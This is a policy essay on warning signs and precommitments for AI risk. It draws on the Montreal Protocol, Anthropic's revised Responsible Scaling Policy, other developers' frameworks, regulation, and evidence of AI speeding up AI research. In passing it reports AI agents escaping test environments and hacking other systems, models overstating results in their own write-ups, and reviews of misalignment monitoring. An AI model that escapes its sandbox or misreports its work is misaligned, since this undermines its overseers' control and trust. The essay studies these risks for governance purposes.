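Coal miners used to take canaries underground because bad air affected the birds before it affected people. In *Artificial Canaries*, a 2021 paper reprinted in Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone propose a method for finding similar warning signs in AI research. It starts from an event that people are worried about and has three steps:

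1. Ask experts which milestones stand between today's AI and that event. The questions should draw on what the experts know from their own work. A machine-learning researcher may be bad at predicting human-level AI but good at explaining where current methods fail.
2. Have the experts draw a map of how the milestones depend on one another. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B possible.
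3. Look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks that everything beyond them depends on. These are the canaries.

Their first example is election manipulation. They suggest interviewing people who run online influence campaigns about what holds them back. In 2021, one plausible answer was that voters stopped chatting once they noticed they were talking to a bot. Language experts could then map the skills a more convincing bot would need. Sentiment analysis, which means judging the feeling expressed in a text, might turn out to be a canary.

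That bottleneck has since eased. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. They also report that real-world use of AI for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread. So a canary can correctly signal a capability without showing when harm will follow, or how much.

The second illustration is AI that matches an average adult on the abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts about the obstacles to building it, and the two researchers mapped these obstacles themselves. From the map they identified three candidate canaries: forming abstract representations that can be recombined, storing and reusing knowledge flexibly, and reasoning about things that cannot be observed directly, such as other people's intentions. All three are hard to measure, so they are poor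 triggers for regulation, but they may still help direct research.

Of the trends described earlier, the ability to solve hard problems without written reasoning would be a good candidate for a threshold. AISI already measures it as a number of minutes, so officials could choose the number at which to act.

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that a wrong map could draw attention to the wrong research, and that a good one could help developers make faster progress. They still prefer a map to the likely alternative, in which officials rely on individual experts' opinions. They also hope that a specific warning sign, or canary, would give the public something definite to debate while there is time to influence the outcome. However accurate the canary is, this only works if the delay between it and the harm is at least as long as the lead time needed to act.

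### False alarms and missed signals

Cremer and Whittlestone favor a low threshold for calling something a warning sign, because they would rather spend a little too much on monitoring false signs than miss a real one. A sign that is usually wrong can still be useful. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 trends will end in serious harm, and a warning sign detects 40 of them but also goes off for 95 of the 950 harmless trends.

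Of the 135 alarms, 95 are false, so the chance of harm after an alarm is only 30%. That is still above 4.8%, the threshold for acting given the costs in the original example, so the institution should act. Without an alarm, the chance of harm is 10 in 865, or 1.2%, and waiting is better. Following the sign therefore leads to the right decision in both situations. An institution that relies on it should say beforehand that about 70% of its alarms will be false, because the public will otherwise take each false alarm as proof of incompetence.

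Missed signals are harder to study because nobody notices them at the time. One that was later discovered involved the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in early spring was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed unbelievable. Data from American and Japanese satellites passing overhead had not alerted anyone to the loss. Benedick (2005) explains in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the satellites' computers automatically rejected readings far below what existing models predicted, to avoid swamping scientists with data.

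The collapse also came without a gradual decline to serve as a warning. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level with no visible effect on ozone before it crossed a threshold that nobody had expected, at about two parts per billion. Someone who watched only the ozone would have concluded that chlorine was harmless. Monitoring the cause, chlorine, was a better way to see the danger because chlorine had been rising for decades.

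Tests of AI models can miss signals too, even when the models don't recognize that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They scored about the same on standard benchmarks as more reliable models, so the benchmarks alone would not have revealed the problem.

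### When an indicator becomes a target

An indicator can also stop working because people start to act on it, which turns it into a target. Economists call this Goodhart's law. If a high score on a test of dangerous skills delays a product by six months, the developer has a reason to lower the score, and making the model safer is only one way to do that.

Thresholds based on computing power show how this could happen. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Training computation was a reasonable proxy for capability while most progress came from larger training runs. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold does not count. This makes the proxy worse even if no developer is trying to avoid the rules. A developer could also now train a model just below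 the limit and make up the difference with more computation when the model is used.

Several indicators are harder for a developer to influence than one. Testers can also publish the threshold but keep the questions secret, so that outsiders can see when it has been crossed but developers cannot train for the test. Someone should regularly compare the indicator with what happens in real use and replace it when the two no longer match.

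### What negotiators knew in 1987

The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty to protect the ozone layer, is probably the best-known case of governments acting on incomplete evidence. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine fragment can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules.

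By September 1987, measurements suggested that ozone was falling, but they were disputed. *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, a talk by Albritton, a scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), describes the evidence the negotiators heard. Ground stations had recorded a fall in ozone of about 4% in the 1980s, and a satellite had recorded a fall of about 13% at high latitudes and altitudes. But volcanic dust could distort some of the ground readings, the satellite's sensors drifted, and six or seven years was arguably too short to establish a trend. Scientists did not yet know what had caused the Antarctic hole, so nobody cited it as a reason for the treaty.

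The theory was much stronger. If CFC emissions kept growing by 3% a year, models predicted that the world would lose about 10% of its ozone in less than 75 years. A freeze would keep the average loss to about 2% or less, but the loss would still reach 4% at 40° north and as much as 7% at 60° north. Most of the chlorine compounds would stay in the atmosphere for about a century, so a limited cut right away would do more good in the long run than a drastic cut later. This gave negotiators a physical reason to believe that late action would be less effective, which was only an assumption in the calculation above.

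Congress had already set the standard of evidence in 1977, when it authorized the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger public health. The agency did not have to prove that harm had occurred. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, sees this as a deliberately low threshold for action.

### A treaty that could tighten

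The original limits were moderate. According to Albritton, countries were to freeze CFCs at 1986 levels in 1990, then cut them to 80% of those levels in 1994 and 50% in 1999. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* also requires members to assess the controls from 1990 and at least every four years after that. They can adjust the limits by consensus or, as a last resort, by a two-thirds vote, so one reluctant country cannot block a change.

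In March 1988, six months after the signing and sooner than anyone had planned for, an international panel confirmed that ozone had declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. CFCs and related chemicals were responsible, and the models behind the treaty had underestimated the damage. In response, members tightened the limits. A later version of the text, in a compendium by the Marine Mammal Commission, cuts the permitted amount of the original CFCs to zero and schedules a 1992 review to speed up the timetable. The list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from 8 to more than 90.

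Every country has now ratified the treaty. If current policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The reviews continue, with the next due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

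Industry made this easier. A coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted the idea of international controls in September 1986, before formal negotiations began. Once the treaty guaranteed that the CFC market would shrink, companies raced to develop substitutes, which came sooner and cost less than forecast. Benedick has an obvious interest in presenting the treaty as a triumph, but the ozone figures support the claim that it worked.

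One success doesn't show that acting early is usually worthwhile. People remember the Montreal Protocol because the theory behind it turned out to be right, and far fewer would admire a treaty against a harmless chemical. Parson argues that controls adopted under deep uncertainty must be able to loosen as well as tighten. The Montreal controls were tightened but never had to be loosened, so the case doesn't show whether they could have been.

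### Where AI differs

The negotiators in 1987 had a strong theory, although the measurements were disputed. AI researchers have thousands of test results but no theory that converts a score into an expected amount of harm, and developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do. Negotiators of an AI agreement therefore could not present anything like the ozone forecasts for each latitude.

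CFCs were also easier to regulate than AI. A treaty can list chemicals by name, and the damage they do depends mainly on physics and chemistry. The harm from an AI model depends much more on who uses it and for what. Training a frontier model is more like Parson's manageable cases, because it costs hundreds of millions of dollars and only a few companies can do it. That is a reason to apply the strictest controls to training and release, and to expect less from rules about use. Controls on release matter especially for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them afterwards.

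AI developers will probably resist limits for longer than CFC producers did, because CFC producers could sell substitutes to the same customers, while AI developers have no comparable product to offer in place of a more capable model.

The biggest difference between CFCs and AI is speed. At 3% growth a year, CFC emissions would have risen by about 13% in the four years between reviews. A measure of AI risk that doubled every six months would rise 256-fold in the same time. An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's adjustable limits, but its members would have to review them every few months or decide in advance what will happen at each level of risk, as in an if-then commitment.

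## Do commitments made in advance hold?

In an if-then commitment, people agree on a trigger and a response before anyone knows whose model will be the first to meet the trigger. If a model later does, they apply the response without reopening the question of whether the danger is real. For instance, a developer might promise to withhold any model that gives novices serious help with making a biological weapon until it has filters that reliably block such requests. It is better to decide how much risk is acceptable before such a model exists, because once it does, the developer will have spent a lot of money on it and customers will be waiting.

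A sound commitment has four parts:

- a measurable trigger, so that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on whether a model has crossed the line;
- a prepared response that the developer is able to carry out;
- an independent judge, who decides when the developer has to act;
- a penalty that makes a breach cost more than it gains.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, first circulated in 2023) was an early call for this approach. It proposed policies that trigger automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Strict requirements would take effect if AI advanced quickly and relax if it slowed, so people would not have to agree on a forecast first. Companies' own if-then commitments, with independent scrutiny, were meant to apply only until governments finished writing the rules.

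### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, describes it as the first framework of its kind and reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe.

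Anthropic then revised the policy several times. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the main steps:

- In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also extended one of the limits on the time between full assessments from three months to six.
- In March 2025 it gave up a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.
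- In May 2025 it decided that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. For example, the three-month limit had made teams test often but less well. The October 2024 version also widened the escape clause, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

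Anthropic did build its ASL-3 protections under the pledge, including classifiers that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. The company still counts the pressure to meet such deadlines as one of the policy's successes.

### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on February 24, 2026, without the pledge to pause. The company's main reason was the race between developers. It argued that if one company paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

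Another reason is that a commitment can put pressure on a company's own testing. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. But a company should not be the only judge of a test if a bad result would force it to halt its main business.

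The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list is fairly modest and includes keeping the ASL-3 protections. The second has the expensive items, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model. Two new documents are supposed to make up for the difference. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead with them.

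Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. To tell whether either condition applies, Anthropic would need to know what its rivals are doing in private, and it concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information.

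According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if others were careless, but it now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### Broken promise or honest correction?

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and then warmed to it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an open change to a promise the company would have found a way out of later. They also value the Risk Reports, partly because these can cover unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally. But they think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act, and a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high while defending the release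 will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the transparency.

Mowshowitz agrees that it is better to admit a change than to break a promise silently, but argues that Anthropic did break promises that people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka nevertheless considers the old policy unworkable. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new version, accepts that the original text and many employees' statements made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were, and that this deserves criticism.

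The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made probably the most important objection, that people need to be able to rely on a commitment when conditions are unfavorable. Competition was the main foreseeable threat to a pledge to pause, and Anthropic gave it as the reason for dropping the pledge. Anthropic may have been right that pausing alone would do little good. But if so, that was also largely true in 2023, and the pledge should have included the condition prominently from the start. In a second essay, Mowshowitz calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", which seems fair.

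### Other developers' frameworks

Gallagher, a critic of AI companies, writes for a project that tracks their safety policies. In each of the article's three other cases, a different part of a commitment failed.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Critics read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. It said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the dispute before the release.

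Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". An updated reasoning mode for Gemini 3 scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google pointed to its evaluations of the older model, but later said it had also done further safety tests.

xAI had a trigger that anyone could check. It would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week after publishing this rule, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the rule did not apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. That could reflect a real improvement, but a score one point below the limit is also what Goodhart's law would lead us to expect. Either way, a precise number did not help much when the company that had set it could also decide when it counted.

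### Outside review of the Risk Reports

Version 3.0 relies heavily on Risk Reports, so outside reviews of them are a good test of whether transparency can replace a pledge to pause. In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this claim, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

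The second report, from August, included unflattering information that a purely promotional document would have left out. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also covers unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and training that put grading pressure on models' chains of thought.

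METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They found that the report did not adequately rule out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

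That is reassuring about the models of summer 2026 but much less so about their successors. If a later model is able to do a lot of harm, the argument that it is too weak to be dangerous no longer applies.

The review had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, described their review as relatively lightweight, and had to give Anthropic the right to veto or redact it. Anthropic did neither, and METR did not change any conclusions. The terms improved in October, when Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Redactions are still a problem. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that when METR investigated how much AI was speeding up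 Anthropic's research, the public version omitted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

The reviews have therefore given the public better information than Anthropic's own assessment would have. But the October verdict did not oblige Anthropic to do anything. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic was supposed to stop the work if it could not show that the safeguards were good enough.

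### A threshold inside the margin of error

Version 3.0 has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. Anthropic's working definition was a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018–2024, in one year. *Risk Report* (2026) shows that Anthropic had already updated this threshold by August.

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach the threshold and was considering changes to the policy, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. On November 9, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the last two statements can both be true, because the system card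 was about a single model and the statement to investors was about the progress Anthropic expected from future ones.

Mowshowitz disputes the first statement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The central estimate was that progress had sped up 1.88-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 out of 100 versions of the calculation gave a result of 2 or more. The model had not crossed the line if the rule is that the central estimate must reach 2, but it had if the developer has to show that the true figure is below 2. When a threshold doesn't specify which rule applies, whoever interprets it decides whether it has been crossed.

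The delay may also have been longer than a day. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In that case, Anthropic's announcement came almost four months late. The threshold allowed Anthropic to act on expected as well as observed progress, which is useful because a warning has to come before the danger. Without that provision, the announcement would have come even later.

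### Rules that developers can't drop

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it also lets them weaken that framework. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the act does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one.

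The penalty is also small. Gallagher gives the maximum as $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was then approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If that is right, California could not have enforced the pledge to pause even before Anthropic dropped it. Amodei has defended both the separate framework and the new RSP as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

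The EU's AI Act is harder to escape because it makes assessing and reducing systemic risks a legal duty, which developers can't rewrite. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The act also lets the Commission demand documents and have a model withdrawn.

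| | Who sets the trigger | Who judges | Penalty | Can the developer weaken it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Damage to its reputation | Yes |
| Version 3.0, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, with some outside review | Damage to its reputation | Yes |
| SB 53 | The developer | California's attorney general, through the courts | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes a justification |
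| EU AI Act | Mostly the developer, within duties set by law | The European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover, or loss of the market | It can weaken its framework but not the legal duty |

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the largest European fine would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. A developer that expected to lose more than this by delaying a model might prefer to pay the fine, though losing the European market is a more serious threat.

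The Commission has not yet shown how it will use these powers. In December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

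### The case against rigid triggers

A trigger written years in advance may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep running on its own as a reason for stricter safeguards. A year later, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require ASL-3 protections. If Anthropic had been unable to change the rule, it would have spent a lot of effort on safeguards it considered unnecessary.

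A list of triggers can also omit the danger that arises first. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed the RSP's references to cyber operations. Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Amodei says that the company first had models of this class in February and did not make them generally available until June, at a significant commercial cost. So one of Anthropic's most expensive acts of restraint was a decision made at the time, about a danger for which its policy had no threshold. Its decision to delay a training run in November was also made at the time. Mowshowitz wrote in April that there was more hope for a company taking a stand "right now" than for one promising to take a stand later.

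This is a good argument for keeping room for judgment, but not for relying on it. Other developers and governments cannot plan around restraint they cannot predict, and a company that is careful this year may have different managers or more impatient investors next year.

The objection about losing the lead is harder to assess. It holds only if a developer that pauses will lose its influence, and if that influence was making the world safer. Both may be true of Anthropic, but every developer can believe the same about itself, and if they all act on that belief, none will pause. The objection is much weaker against a rule that binds all competitors.

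### What makes a commitment more likely to hold

Judging by the record, commitments are more likely to hold when a developer can carry them out without severe harm to its business. Anthropic put the ASL-3 protections in place, which was difficult but possible, and abandoned its promise to halt its main business indefinitely. Several smaller steps, such as a fixed delay for outside review followed by limits on internal use, would probably have lasted longer than one drastic step. A developer would also lose less by admitting that a model has crossed a threshold.

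A commitment should also state what happens when the evidence is unclear. One option is to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless the developer can show that it has not. This will cause some false alarms, which is another reason to keep the first response modest.

Developers need to be able to correct bad triggers, but they should not be able to change the trigger for a model they have already built. A rule could limit changes to models whose training has not begun, or require an outside body to approve any change that weakens a safeguard. Neither SB 53 nor version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP has such a rule. Anthropic's board approves changes to the RSP, and the company can publish them on the day they take effect.

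The judge needs access, freedom to publish and no other business with the developer. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, which reviews the company from inside, is the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. METR's new terms look better on this point.

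Finally, somebody other than the developers has to set the minimum standard. Gallagher compares this to financial accounting in the United States, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which governments would define the results they want and license private bodies to work out the technical methods. The tests could then change as quickly as the models do, without developers choosing them. No such system existed when Gallagher wrote. Leading developers have since signed an accord on outside auditors at the White House, but it is voluntary.

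## What can institutions do when AI speeds up the trend?

The rule for how early to start a response assumed that a risk doubles at a steady rate. AI capabilities may not grow that steadily, because developers increasingly use AI to build better AI. A stronger model speeds up research, so the next one arrives sooner and speeds it up further. Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement, although many reserve the term for AI that designs its successor without human help. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round also leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps to build the next one.

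### What shrinking doublings do to a deadline

The table is an illustration, not an estimate. It shows how many months four doublings take if the first takes six.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes the same time | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Each takes 80% as long as the one before | 6 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 17.7 |
| Each takes 125% as long as the one before | 6 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 11.7 | 34.6 |

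If a risk doubles every six months, a ministry that needs 18 months to introduce a safeguard would finish after three doublings, when the risk is at eight times its original level. If the doubling time shrinks, the ministry would finish after four doublings, when the risk is at 16 times its original level. A response that takes 24 months would then have to start when the risk is below 1/128 of the danger level, because seven doublings fit into that period. With steady doublings, it could start at 1/16.

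If the pattern in the second row continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 30 months. That is impossible, so something would have to interrupt the pattern, but we can't tell when from the arithmetic. The third row shows what happens if research gets harder faster than AI can compensate, for example because developers run short of computing power or good ideas.

Evidence also goes out of date sooner. A six-month-old test result shows half the current level if capabilities double every six months, and a quarter if they double every three. The International AI Safety Report was supposed to be annual. Its first edition appeared in January 2025, but by October its leaders had to publish an early update, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Between the two, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems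 that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to about 25%.

The same thing has since happened to the tests that developers rely on to track this trend. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress.

### How fast is Anthropic moving?

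The most direct evidence on the strength of the feedback comes from a single company. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

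One index combines benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including three it had not released. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez says they cannot explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

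Outsiders can check very little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on the three unreleased models.

Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR had good reason to be careful with this figure, which comes from informal polls and interviews. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected to the company's use of a similar staff survey, partly because METR's own earlier research showed how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

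Even if the 12 is accurate, the overall speed-up could be only twofold. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work in a research project 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The project then takes about half as long as before (0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time). Making the AI infinitely fast at the same 55% would only raise the speed-up from 2.0 to 2.2, whereas extending the 12-fold gain to 80% of the work would raise it to 3.75. (Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.) The share of the work that AI can do therefore matters more than how quickly it does it. Epoch AI has started tracking that share by rating over sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates them.

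METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. However, it changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times as more data arrived, and it is not confident that it has found them all.

### What AI still does badly on its own

Epoch AI's October test required models to invent a training method comparable to a human-designed one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human-designed method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved only 2%, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence that they can invent one.

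Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no single score to improve. They gave agents the central question of a strong unpublished paper, then had the paper's own authors grade the result. The agents therefore could not look up the answer, and the graders knew the subject far better than an overworked peer reviewer would. The agents managed all the engineering on two such questions, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. With only two papers, the result is better evidence of what agents lacked in mid-2026 than of how often they fail.

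The gap between tests and ordinary work may also be large. METR's best-known measure is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. According to Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026), it rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours by spring 2026. Naam replies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts like METR's rely on tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart had predicted. Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic had not published anything as detailed.

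These findings can be reconciled with METR's. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic mainly by assisting people, and a model can be a very good assistant long before it can choose a worthwhile question or recognize a dead end. Anthropic's unreleased models are also stronger than the ones Kirgis and colleagues tested. So the feedback already exists, at least at one company, but it still depends on people. Forecasters disagree about how long that will last.

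### Why forecasts differ by more than a decade

In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026, all the authors judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development by a lot. The project's previous update had reported that its dates had barely changed. Until November, even the author with the earliest date had given only even odds that such AI would arrive before 2029. The authors also put the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main new evidence was an estimate that AI is speeding up research at one company.

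In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are treating a possibility as a baseline. Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but in the debate that Patel published in November, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert.

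Some of the difference is about definitions. Replacing AI researchers is a much narrower achievement than automating all work, so a date of 2027 for the first and 2040 for the second would not strictly contradict each other. But forecasters also disagree on substance. Someone who expects early dates has to believe that faster progress on well-specified tasks will carry over to messy ones, which Naam's data give a reason to doubt. They also have to believe that no bottleneck will appear, though research needs experiments as well as ideas, and a million AI researchers would still have to share a limited number of chips. METR looked for this kind of limit and found none that would bind within a year, but a year is short compared with the 13 years between the two dates.

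Small differences in the assumed feedback produce large differences in the date, as the table of doublings shows. Eight doublings take about two years if each takes 80% as long as the last, and four years if each takes the same time. One year of noisy data from one company is hardly enough to tell the two cases apart. An institution would do better to check whether its plans work in both cases than to pick the forecaster it trusts most.

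### Slowing development

The most direct response is to slow the trend. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the tools to do this, not for an immediate slowdown. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for developers to improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. It adds that progress "will still seem fast". METR's estimate supports this, since it implies that Anthropic could halve its current pace and still move at about the speed of early 2025.

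In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the laboratories, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under this legislation, the government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, has called for one until alignment and security are much better.

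On its own, Anthropic is also delaying its next training run by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) modeled the training delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

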